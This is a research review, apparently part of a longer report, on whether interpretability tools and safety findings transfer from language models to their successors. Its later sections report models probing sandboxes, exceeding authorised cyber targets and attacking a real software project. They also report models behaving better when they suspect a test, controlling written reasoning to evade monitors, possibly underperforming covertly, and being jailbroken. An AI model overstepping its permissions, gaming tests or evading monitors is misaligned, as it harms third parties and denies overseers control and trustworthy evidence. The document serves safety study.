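Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

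Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given one attempt at a problem, but the base models caught up or overtook them when given many. This held across several model families and training algorithms, in mathematics and programming. They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach. The paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

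Zhang and colleagues' models behave similarly. The trained 4-billion-parameter model leads the base model by 9.5 points with one attempt and by 8.6 with 64, but with 256 attempts both solve about 61% of the problems. When the base model uses the trained model's choices wherever the two disagree, it solves 67.5%. So the trained model's choices can help with problems that it rarely solves itself, perhaps because training has made its answers less varied. The improvement over the base model could be chance, though, since its confidence interval just includes zero.

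The main objection to Yue and colleagues is that a fall in pass@256 can hide real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable.

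They attribute the losses to overtraining. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it in 256, so more practice on that problem can't expand the set of problems it can solve, but still makes its answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

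When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Under GRPO the model would learn nothing from these problems, but this version penalises every wrong answer, even when every answer in the group is wrong. A more refined method, which gives most weight to such problems, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. The gain was 10 points on AIME 2025, which is only three more of its 30 problems, and at most 0.4 points on each of the other tests.

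A model can fail a problem 256 times and still be capable of solving it. If its chance of success is 0.2% per attempt, it will fail all 256 about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues analysed this kind of sampling noise, but no finite number of failed attempts can show that a solution is impossible rather than very unlikely.

Yue and colleagues' measurements seem to hold for standard training, but they don't rule out that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) suggests that preserving rare solutions, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones should be separate goals, because a single reward for correct answers doesn't distinguish between them.

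A model can also solve new problems without new mechanisms. If it can already set subgoals, calculate and check its results, it might solve a harder problem just by combining these steps in a better order. Chen and colleagues can therefore be right that training extends what a model can solve, even if Venhoff and colleagues are right that it mostly reuses old mechanisms.

### Changes in the overall shape of representations

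Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's final-layer activations effectively use. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction $i$, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank is 2 when two directions each account for half the variation, and about 1.4 when one accounts for 90% and the other for 10%.

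The researchers followed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through three stages of post-training. Effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and training on human preferences, then fell during reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, the model did better than before with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

This fits the idea that fine-tuning on examples adds something while reinforcement learning concentrates what is already there. But the evidence comes from one model, and the researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational. Effective rank is also a poor guide to mechanisms, because a model can change how much it uses a direction without changing the direction's function. Directions with little variation can also matter a lot. When Li, Agrawal and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from a base model,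 OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on a science test barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%. Keeping only those ten reduced its accuracy to 15.5%.

### How many parameters change

In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small part of a model's weights. Later work has confirmed this but given it a less interesting explanation, so it may be weaker evidence than it seems that a reasoning model is nearly the same as its base model.

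Models usually run on weights in BF16, a low-precision number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calculates that a weight must change by about 1/256 of its size before the change shows up in this format. For a weight of 0.5, that is about 0.002. A change of 0.0005 is lost in rounding, but the training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weight, where four such changes add up to one large enough to show up in BF16. Large steps make reinforcement learning unstable, so developers use small ones, and most changes stay below the threshold.

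*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that about 99% of the weights look unchanged in BF16 when the trainer sends an update to the model copies that generate the attempts, even though nearly all the weights may have changed at higher precision. It also draws on a theory by Zhu and colleagues that updates tend to avoid the directions that dominate the pretrained weights. If the theory is right, the training might leave the most important pretrained structure alone, which would be better evidence of continuity than the number of weights that look unchanged.

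The visible changes are also spread widely. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that a single training step changes a few entries in almost every weight matrix. *Sparsity Curse* (2026), which compares finished models with their base models, finds most of the changes in the middle layers. Both results are evidence against the idea that reasoning sits in one small, separate part of the network.

*Sparsity Curse* also found that reinforcement learning changed different models' weights in different directions, whereas fine-tuning on examples tended to change them in shared directions. Two reasoning models could therefore stay close to their base models and still learn largely different things. Small weight changes can also have large effects, just as adding a few vectors greatly improved Venhoff and colleagues' base models.

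### How much comes from working longer

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that most of the gain from reasoning training comes from letting models work for longer. He used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, which can reason at different lengths, and assumed that its base model was the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He plotted accuracy against the number of tokens written and measured how far the older model fell below the newer one's trend at the same length. He attributed that gap to better reasoning per token and the rest of the improvement to working for longer.

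| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Further gain from longer working (points) | Share from longer working |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

This makes it more plausible that training reuses old mechanisms, since a model can get further by applying the same computation more times. But the base model couldn't have made the same gains just by writing more. According to Ord, reinforcement learning teaches a model to make productive use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. The failure of the "Wait" rule in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also suggests that using longer reasoning well takes skill. Ord's split therefore shows where the gains appear, but the training may be responsible for both parts.

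In a reply, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) agrees that the gains come largely with longer reasoning. It disputes Ord's further claim that matching the benefit of 100 times more computing power when a model is used takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. That estimate relies on a few points from OpenAI charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis, and training methods have probably improved since.

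Epoch AI also points out that later models need fewer tokens for the same result. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. Longer reasoning can't explain that improvement, which could come from a better base model, better training or both.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes a different objection. A person needs about twice as long for a task that is twice as big, and nobody would say the person had improved merely by working longer. Similarly, if a new model writes more because it can now finish larger tasks, those tasks require the extra tokens. The post suggests that most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, although its graphs illustrate the distinction with invented data. On this view, the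 ability to stay on track through a long task is a real change in the model. Ord's tests reveal little about this ability because they consist of short problems.

### From small mathematical models to the frontier

Venhoff and colleagues' largest model has 32 billion parameters, and they limited answers to 2,048 tokens. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 140 steps on about 7,500 mathematics problems. Frontier developers use far more reinforcement learning, and much of it involves long tasks in which a model writes code, uses tools and reacts to the results.

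There are some reasons to expect the same pattern there. A larger base model probably has more mechanisms to draw on, as the results for R1's students suggest. Reinforcement learning also provides little information per hour of training, according to the Oxford Martin estimate. Epoch AI says that models are quickly getting better at reasoning within a single pass through the network, before they write anything, and that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to be the cause. If so, a new base model may change the computation behind each token more than reasoning training does.

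Other evidence suggests that reasoning training adds mechanisms. The hybrids recovered less of the gap on hard problems as the ORZ models grew, and small changes to the weights can add up over a much longer training run. Epoch AI also says that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible, such as long software tasks, that earlier models could not do however much computing power they were given at the time of use. Pretraining text contains many worked mathematics problems but probably far fewer complete records of someone working through a long computer task, including the mistakes. A model may therefore have to learn more from scratch for agentic work than for mathematics. This is speculative, and as with mathematics, a new ability might only combine old mechanisms.

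Researchers could repeat the hybrid experiment on a model with heavy agentic training if its developer also released the base model. They would first need new categories. Venhoff and colleagues say that theirs are biased towards mathematics, often with features just for numerical calculation. An agent also has to recover from failed commands, for example, or decide that a task is finished.

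## Whether interpretability tools carry over to a different model

Researchers can test whether two models are similar enough for safety work by trying a tool built on one model on the other. This is more direct than using similarity scores, which don't show how much similarity is enough. If a detector of harmful requests still works on the new model, the two models represent such requests similarly enough for that purpose, even if their CKA score is low.

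### Probes, steering directions and maps

A probe is a simple classifier that detects a property of the input from a model's activations. It multiplies the activations $h$ at one layer by learned weights $w$ and sums the results to get a score $w\cdot h$. A monitor can raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

A steering direction is a vector $v$ that researchers add to a model's activations to change what the model does. They usually find it by averaging the activations over prompts with some property and subtracting the average over prompts without it. While the model writes, they replace the activations $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In many chat models, adding one such direction makes the model refuse harmless requests.

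A good probe may be a poor steering direction, because it can use anything that correlates with the property, including activity that has little effect on the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared probing and steering directions in three models in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The best probe for truthfulness had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in average activations, when both were applied at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally.

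Researchers can't copy either tool straight into an unrelated model, because the two models' units don't correspond. They first run the same prompts through both models and fit a linear map that predicts model B's activations from model A's:

$$h_B\approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A+b.$$

A steering direction $v$ then becomes $M_{A\to B}\,v$. For a probe, researchers need the reverse map, which translates B's activations into A's terms so that A's probe can score them. Apart from a constant, the score is

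$$w\cdot(M_{B\to A}\,h_B)=(M_{B\to A}^{\top}w)\cdot h_B,$$

so the carried probe is $M_{B\to A}^{\top}w$. Fitting either map takes activations from both models but no labels.

### Successors that start from the old weights

An interpretability tool built for one model may work unchanged on a model trained from its weights, even after a sizeable internal change. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them without retraining to the chat versions and to reasoning models trained on DeepSeek R1's worked answers. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Yet the probes' AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, never fell by more than 0.015.

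Part of what carried over was sensitivity to alarming words, since the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in one test set. Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because their activations barely differed from the base model's (cosine similarity of at least 0.9998). This fits the evidence that such training changes little inside a model, though the similarity figure comes from a preliminary run.

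A probe can also fail in practice after a model update even if its AUC barely changes. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied 16 public model updates that kept the old model's width and number of layers. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept that threshold when the model changed. The AUC never moved by more than 0.0058 in their 18 main comparisons, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of them and at least halved in another. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

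A shift in the scores can raise the false positive rate without changing how prompts are ranked. Suppose harmless prompts' scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the scores of harmful and harmless prompts alike, the same threshold flags 15% of the harmless ones.

Shire and Kim could usually repair this by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and resetting the threshold. But when they replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

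Another approach trains the probe on how similar each input is to a set of reference prompts, instead of on the activations. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that rerunning the reference prompts through the updated model sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

Sparse autoencoders also often still work after small changes to a model. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, removed half the weights in the main layers of Gemma 2 2B. An autoencoder trained on the intact model described the reduced model about as well as one trained on the reduced model itself. But Tsatsos cites a case that looks easier, in which an autoencoder trained on the first Gemma 2B base model described its chat version poorly.

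### Carrying tools between separately trained models

*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It transferred three tools between all 110 ordered pairs of 11 chat models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The tools were a steering direction for refusal, a method that scored candidate answers to multiple-choice questions by how correct they seemed from the activations, and a probe for whether a review was positive or negative.

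They compared each carried tool with the target model's own version:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{E_{\text{carried}}-E_0}{E_{\text{own}}-E_0},$$

where $E$ is the tool's effect and $E_0$ is the result without it. For instance, if a model's own direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 82% and a carried one raises them to 42%, the recovery is 50%.

| What the researchers fitted the map on | Refusal steering | Correctness, ARC (school science) | Correctness, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) |
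|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool is for | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| School mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| No map (a random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% |

A negative figure means the tool was worse at choosing answers than the model was without it. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough for full recovery. When the map included relevant prompts, neither model family nor size made much difference to refusal. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model worked about as well in a 70-billion-parameter one as the larger model's own direction.

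These results are better evidence of shared internals than a similarity score, because they show what a representation does in the second model. But the 102% recovery for refusal is less impressive than it looks, because the 32 added prompts are so informative. The researchers could build a refusal direction from the target's own activations on those same prompts, and it recovered 97%. The map may have found something that was already easy to find in the target.

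The correctness results are harder to explain this way. The most prominent direction in the target's own activations, found without labels, gave a recovery of −14% on ARC, compared with 88% for the tool carried over from the other model. The target contained the information, but researchers needed the other model to find it.

Armstrong and colleagues tested only linear directions and probes, so even full recovery doesn't show that two models use the same computation to determine whether to refuse.

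### Coverage

The map trained on the 5,400 ordinary questions carried over only 16% of the gain on ARC, even though 600 of those questions came from ARC. The correctness tool is meant for a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map was trained only on questions. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to coverage, which is how much the map's training prompts vary along the direction the tool uses.

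Suppose model A represents a prompt with two numbers, topic and risk, and model B stores the same two numbers in the opposite order. A tool that points along $(0.6, 0.8)$ in model A should then point along $(0.8, 0.6)$ in model B. If every prompt used to fit the map from A to B has zero risk, those prompts give no information about where B stores risk, so the map carries over only the topic part of the tool.

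The researchers fitted their maps by ridge regression, which shrinks whatever the data support weakly. If the prompts vary by an amount $s$ along some direction, the map keeps a share $s/(s+\lambda)$ of it, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the shrinkage. The coverage score $c$ is the length of what remains of the tool divided by its original length. With $\lambda=1$, a variation of 99 in topic, and then some added prompts that give a variation of 9 in risk:

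| Prompts used for the map | Tool as carried into B | Angle from B's own tool | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ones only | $(0, 0.59)$ | 53° | 0.59 |
| With some risky ones added | $(0.72, 0.59)$ | 3° | 0.93 |

Armstrong and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the two models correspond linearly on the prompts involved, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

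$$\sin\theta\le\kappa\sqrt{1-c^2},$$

where $\kappa\ge 1$ depends on the pair of models and the tool. In the experiments, refusal directions with coverage of at least 0.95 had an average recovery of 99%, while those below 0.8 recovered 4%. So researchers can check coverage before they trust a carried tool, although a high score can't guarantee success if the models don't correspond linearly.

This limitation is serious when a new model behaves in new ways. The prompts to use for refusal are well known, but nobody could have chosen prompts in advance to cover how OpenAI's long-running model kept looking for ways around its sandbox. The coverage score wouldn't reveal the gap either, because apart from the choice of $\lambda$, it depends only on the old model's activations and the old tool. It can therefore be close to 1 while the new model does something for which no tool exists.

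### Failed transfers

The narrow range of the fitting data explains one reported failure well. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted maps for 20 pairs of models on questions about common misconceptions and tested them on arithmetic. The average $R^2$ was −3.83, far worse than always guessing the average activations. In the other direction it was −1.73. In the later study with 11 models, maps fitted on one subject also failed on others, but a single map fitted on all nine subjects reached an $R^2$ of 0.47, about the same as nine specialised maps.

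A map fitted on eight subjects still scored −0.62 on the ninth. Adding variety alone didn't make the map work on an unfamiliar subject, which a developer would need it to do for a behaviour nobody has sampled.

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports a failure that is harder to explain. Syed trained four small models on insecure code, and the models then inserted code into answers to unrelated questions. Steering each model with an activation direction from that same model reduced the number of such answers by 21 to 51 out of 115. Directions from other models reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of the twelve source-target pairs, but in each of those six, at least one kind of control direction of the same length produced at least half the reduction.

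Random pushes as long as a model's own direction mostly had little effect, so the carried pushes may have been longer. Syed also fitted the maps on the same 115 prompts, which is very few for activations with more than a thousand dimensions. Poor coverage of the activation space could be part of the reason, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with more prompts.

Controls matter for positive results too. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal in which directions carried over from another model had an effect in 71% of cases. That figure alone would be misleading, because the target models' own directions had an effect in 68% of cases and a baseline had one in 66%.

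*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* tested whether a model's whole activation state for a question could be carried over to a second model. A small network translated the state, and the researcher checked whether the result was closer to the second model's own state for that question than to its states for 19 others. It was in 45% to 50% of cases for three pairs of models that read text from left to right, but in 5% of cases, the chance level, for the encoder of FLAN-T5.

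The researcher then inserted the translated states into the second model while it wrote. This moved the text towards the right question in only one of the three pairs. It did so in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state was deliberately wrong, and the result was barely significant after correction for multiple tests ($p=0.047$). Both pairs with Mistral 7B as the target failed, even though their states had matched just as well. In one of the trials counted as a success, the question asked for the square of 9 and the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

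So matching representations didn't ensure that the second model could use them. We can't tell from this small sample whether architecture was the cause, since the models also differ in size, training and numerical precision. The test was also harder than that of Armstrong and colleagues, because it replaced the state at a single position in the text, whereas they added one well-tested direction at every position. Its failure therefore doesn't contradict their result.

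### Which models the tests cover

The 11 models in the 110-pair study are all dense models released in 2024, and none is a reasoning model. No pair matches a model with its next main generation. The study shows that tools can carry over between models from the same year with different recipes, but it doesn't directly test recipes introduced since. Armstrong and colleagues also carried the correctness and sentiment tools between base and chat models. When the map included relevant prompts, recovery was at least 93% for TruthfulQA and sentiment, and 61% to 92% for ARC.

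Sadeghi and Becker's smaller study covers three models, including one with a newer architecture, Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid in which most attention layers use a fixed-size memory. With maps fitted only on neutral sentences from Wikipedia, carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the target probe's advantage over chance, and carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of their effect. Both tools kept at least 80% in only two cases, both of which involved carrying sentiment tools into Qwen3.5. A hybrid design is evidently not a general barrier to carrying tools over, at least for a familiar concept such as sentiment.

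Research on MoE and reasoning models has also started. *VERS* (2026) describes maps and steering for reasoning models, including MoE models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. For the MoE models, it uses the activations after each layer has added its experts' outputs together, so one model's experts don't have to be matched with another's. It reconstructed activations less accurately on reasoning text than on web and chat text, which may mean that reasoning needs separate coverage.

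### Looking for what is new

A map can carry only tools that researchers already have. To look for features they don't know about, they can train a crosscoder on both models. For each piece of text, it computes one list of feature strengths $f_i$, most of them zero, and uses the same list to reconstruct the activations of both models:

$$h_A\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad h_B\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B.$$

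Each feature has its own direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, so the models can have different widths. If a feature helps to reconstruct only model B, its direction in A should end up short. A common measure of how far a feature belongs to B is

$$\frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|},$$

which is 0.5 for a feature of equal length in both and 1 for one found only in B.

Training favours shared features, because a feature that helps reconstruct both models reduces the error twice. Jiralerspong and Bricken counteract this by reserving part of the dictionary for features exclusive to one model, with their direction in the other model fixed at zero. They then use a linear map to carry these supposedly exclusive features into the other model. If a feature steers that model in the same way, it probably wasn't exclusive. Coverage matters here too, since a map fitted on the wrong text could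 make a shared feature look exclusive.

The copyright feature in gpt-oss-20b is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences, because the researchers didn't know about this one beforehand. The comparison also covered types of model missing from the 110-pair study, since both of the models compared are reasoning models and gpt-oss-20b is also an MoE model.

Crosscoders can still miss many differences between models, and their results vary between training runs. With three random seeds, Jiralerspong and Bricken's method found the broad feature for Chinese Communist Party positions every time, but the one for American exceptionalism only twice. Most of the features it labelled exclusive to one model did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour, so people have to sort through them. An exclusive feature means that the other model has no matching direction for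 the concept, though it may still have the concept.

The text used to train a crosscoder matters as much as it does for maps. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of tokens from web pages and chats, and activations from one middle layer of each model. A behaviour that appears only after an hour of work with tools would hardly ever show up in such text. A crosscoder could also miss a dangerous change when both models have the relevant feature but use it differently. For example, an old model and its successor might both represent a restriction as something they could get around, while only the successor tries to.

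## Whether safety-relevant behaviour carried over between releases

A monitor built for one model can work on its successor even if the successor behaves in new ways. Developers still treat the old model's record as evidence about the new one. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, lists "Experience with prior models" as one kind of evidence. That experience is more useful when behaviour changes little between releases. Developers and outside testers published several comparisons of successive models' behaviour in 2026.

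### The model that kept trying

OpenAI's model for long tasks, described in the first section, kept looking for ways around restrictions at which earlier models had stopped. The change may partly be in ability rather than inclination. According to OpenAI, the earlier models were less persistent, but they also failed to find a weakness in the sandbox. If a model stops only because it can't get any further, its good behaviour won't carry over to a successor that can.

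The length of the work matters too. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of breaking an instruction at each step (an invented figure). Over 10 steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 1%. Over 1,000 steps, it is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

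If two models were equally likely to break an instruction at each step, the one that worked for longer would still break more instructions in total. Tests made up of short tasks could easily give both the same score.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

The largest reported improvement came two months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 model, describes a test based on an earlier incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards of the public product, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. Astra also did better on OpenAI's other alignment tests:

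| Test (lower is better) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond the authorised target | 48.2% | 0.0% |
| Bad outcomes in computer tasks chosen to provoke them | 22.0% | 2.4% |
| The same tasks, with an automatic reviewer checking actions | 4.3% | 1.8% |
| Trying to get around a restriction | 0.29% | 0.00% |
| False claims about its own abilities | 12.2% | 4.2% |

Astra did almost 50 percentage points better on the first test than one would have predicted from Sol's record, so the behaviour did not carry over between these releases. The result also shows how much a developer can change once it knows about a problem. OpenAI wrote the test after an incident had revealed this kind of failure, so the result is less informative about failures that nobody has seen yet.

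A score of zero is also consistent with a low violation rate. After 100 runs without a violation, for instance, a true rate of 3% would still be plausible, because $0.97^{100}\approx 0.05$. Across millions of tasks, even a much lower rate would produce many violations.

OpenAI's own caveats are more serious. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, at least in tests where the model is explicitly asked to avoid detection. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes further warnings from the system card, OpenAI's safety document for the model. One concerns how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its reasoning. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with that much control could leave out what a monitor is looking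 for.

According to the card, OpenAI probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to underperform on tests covertly, and if later generations decline as much as this one did, the company would soon have much less confidence in detecting many kinds of misaligned behaviour. This doesn't mean Astra was hiding anything in the tests above. An OpenAI researcher quoted in the post says that monitors still work reliably when they see both the reasoning and the actions, as the company's do in practice. But while Astra's scores improved, one of the means of checking them got worse.

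### Newer Claude models

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that models in its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cyber safeguards, and it found no real-world harm.

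Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with several models in a simulation. They stopped the task just before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. With about four pieces added, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but when allowed to continue, it attacked in every run, even with all 16.

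Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. This gap between answers and behaviour was clearest for three Claude models, and for some of the six it depended on how the question was worded. Claude Opus 5.5, the newest Claude model in the comparison, never attacked. All seven models consistently answered the questions about harm correctly, so a tester who relied on questions would have found no difference between Opus 5.5 and its predecessors.

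Anthropic's own incidents, in which Claude models reached real systems during tests by an outside partner, show the same pattern. *Deviant Machines* (2026) reports that when the situation was recreated, newer models acted harmfully in about 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. That is a big improvement, but 30% is still a high rate.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports two possible explanations for the improvement. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised a test. Newer Claude models do write more often in their reasoning that someone may be testing their alignment, and models that write this generally don't attack.

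Suppose a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs. If it attacks at rate $r_s$ when it suspects one and at rate $r_u$ when it doesn't, the measured rate is

$$R=a\,r_s+(1-a)\,r_u.$$

If a model attacks in half the runs where it doesn't suspect a test and in none where it does, an increase in suspicion from 20% of runs to 90% lowers the measured attack rate from 40% to 5%. The model is still just as dangerous when it suspects nothing. This invented example shows why results from the same test can't simply be compared across releases. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result.

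A model can also behave worse because it thinks a situation is artificial. Mythos 5 often claimed, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated, and used this to justify continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model suspects a test.

Some problems did carry over. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two alignment problems the company had already described in the system cards of earlier models. Experience with those models had therefore shown which kinds of failure to expect, but hadn't prevented them. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar problems in models from other developers, which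 suggests a cause common to the developers' methods.

Resistance to misuse shows a similar pattern. A universal jailbreak is a general method for bypassing a model's safety rules. A UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time testers needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Every system they tested still had a weakness of this kind. A list of an old model's weaknesses may therefore help testers decide where to look in the new one, even when the old rates are badly out of date.

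### Models are becoming harder to monitor

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. For reasoning models, their written reasoning has been an especially useful part of that evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called this a fragile opportunity for AI safety. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that most frontier models were fairly monitorable, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not seem to reduce their monitorability.

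A year later, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several properties that monitoring depends on in UK AISI's tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, they reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

One such property is that a model has to write out its working to solve a hard problem. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), reports the institute's figures. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. The Astra system card, which gives an earlier estimate from the institute, warns that the model may have seen some of the problems in training, so the jump could be smaller than it looks.

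Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when the institute tells them to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use. In simulations, recent models more often went unnoticed by a monitor that saw only their actions. The tests show that newer models can do more without a monitor noticing, but not that they have become more inclined to.

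Tests can directly measure the changes in the previous comparisons, such as a higher rate of attacks. A decline in monitorability is different because it makes every other test harder to interpret.

### Which ingredient was responsible

Because scale and recipe usually change together, these comparisons can't show what caused a change in behaviour. One study from 2026 comes closer.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), a team at OpenAI, examined the decline in monitorability in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* They measured how well models reason without written steps and how well they control what they write. Unwritten reasoning improved with lower perplexity in the base model, and with some changes of architecture. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

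$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely tokens. A larger training run lowers perplexity, but better data can too, so this finding doesn't separate the effect of scale from that of the training recipe. It suggests that a developer could lose monitorability by improving pretraining, even without doing anything unusual to the model's reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link between lower perplexity and reduced monitorability, and asks all frontier labs to publish the same comparison for their models.

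This complicates the argument from convergence. Huh and colleagues found that language models which predict text better have representations more like those of vision models, and that part of the trend held up fairly well for newer models. But better prediction, which may make representations more alike, also seems to make reasoning less visible. Even if the next model's representations are closer to other models', people may be less able to see how it reaches its answers.

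Control over written reasoning seems to depend more on later training. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase it. OpenAI had reported nearly the opposite in March 2026. It found that larger models had somewhat more control, but that more post-training quickly reduced it. Both findings may be right for the models and training methods they cover. But anyone applying the March result to Astra would have expected little control, and Astra had far more than its predecessors. In this case, both a fact about one model and a general finding about how training affects models failed to carry over.

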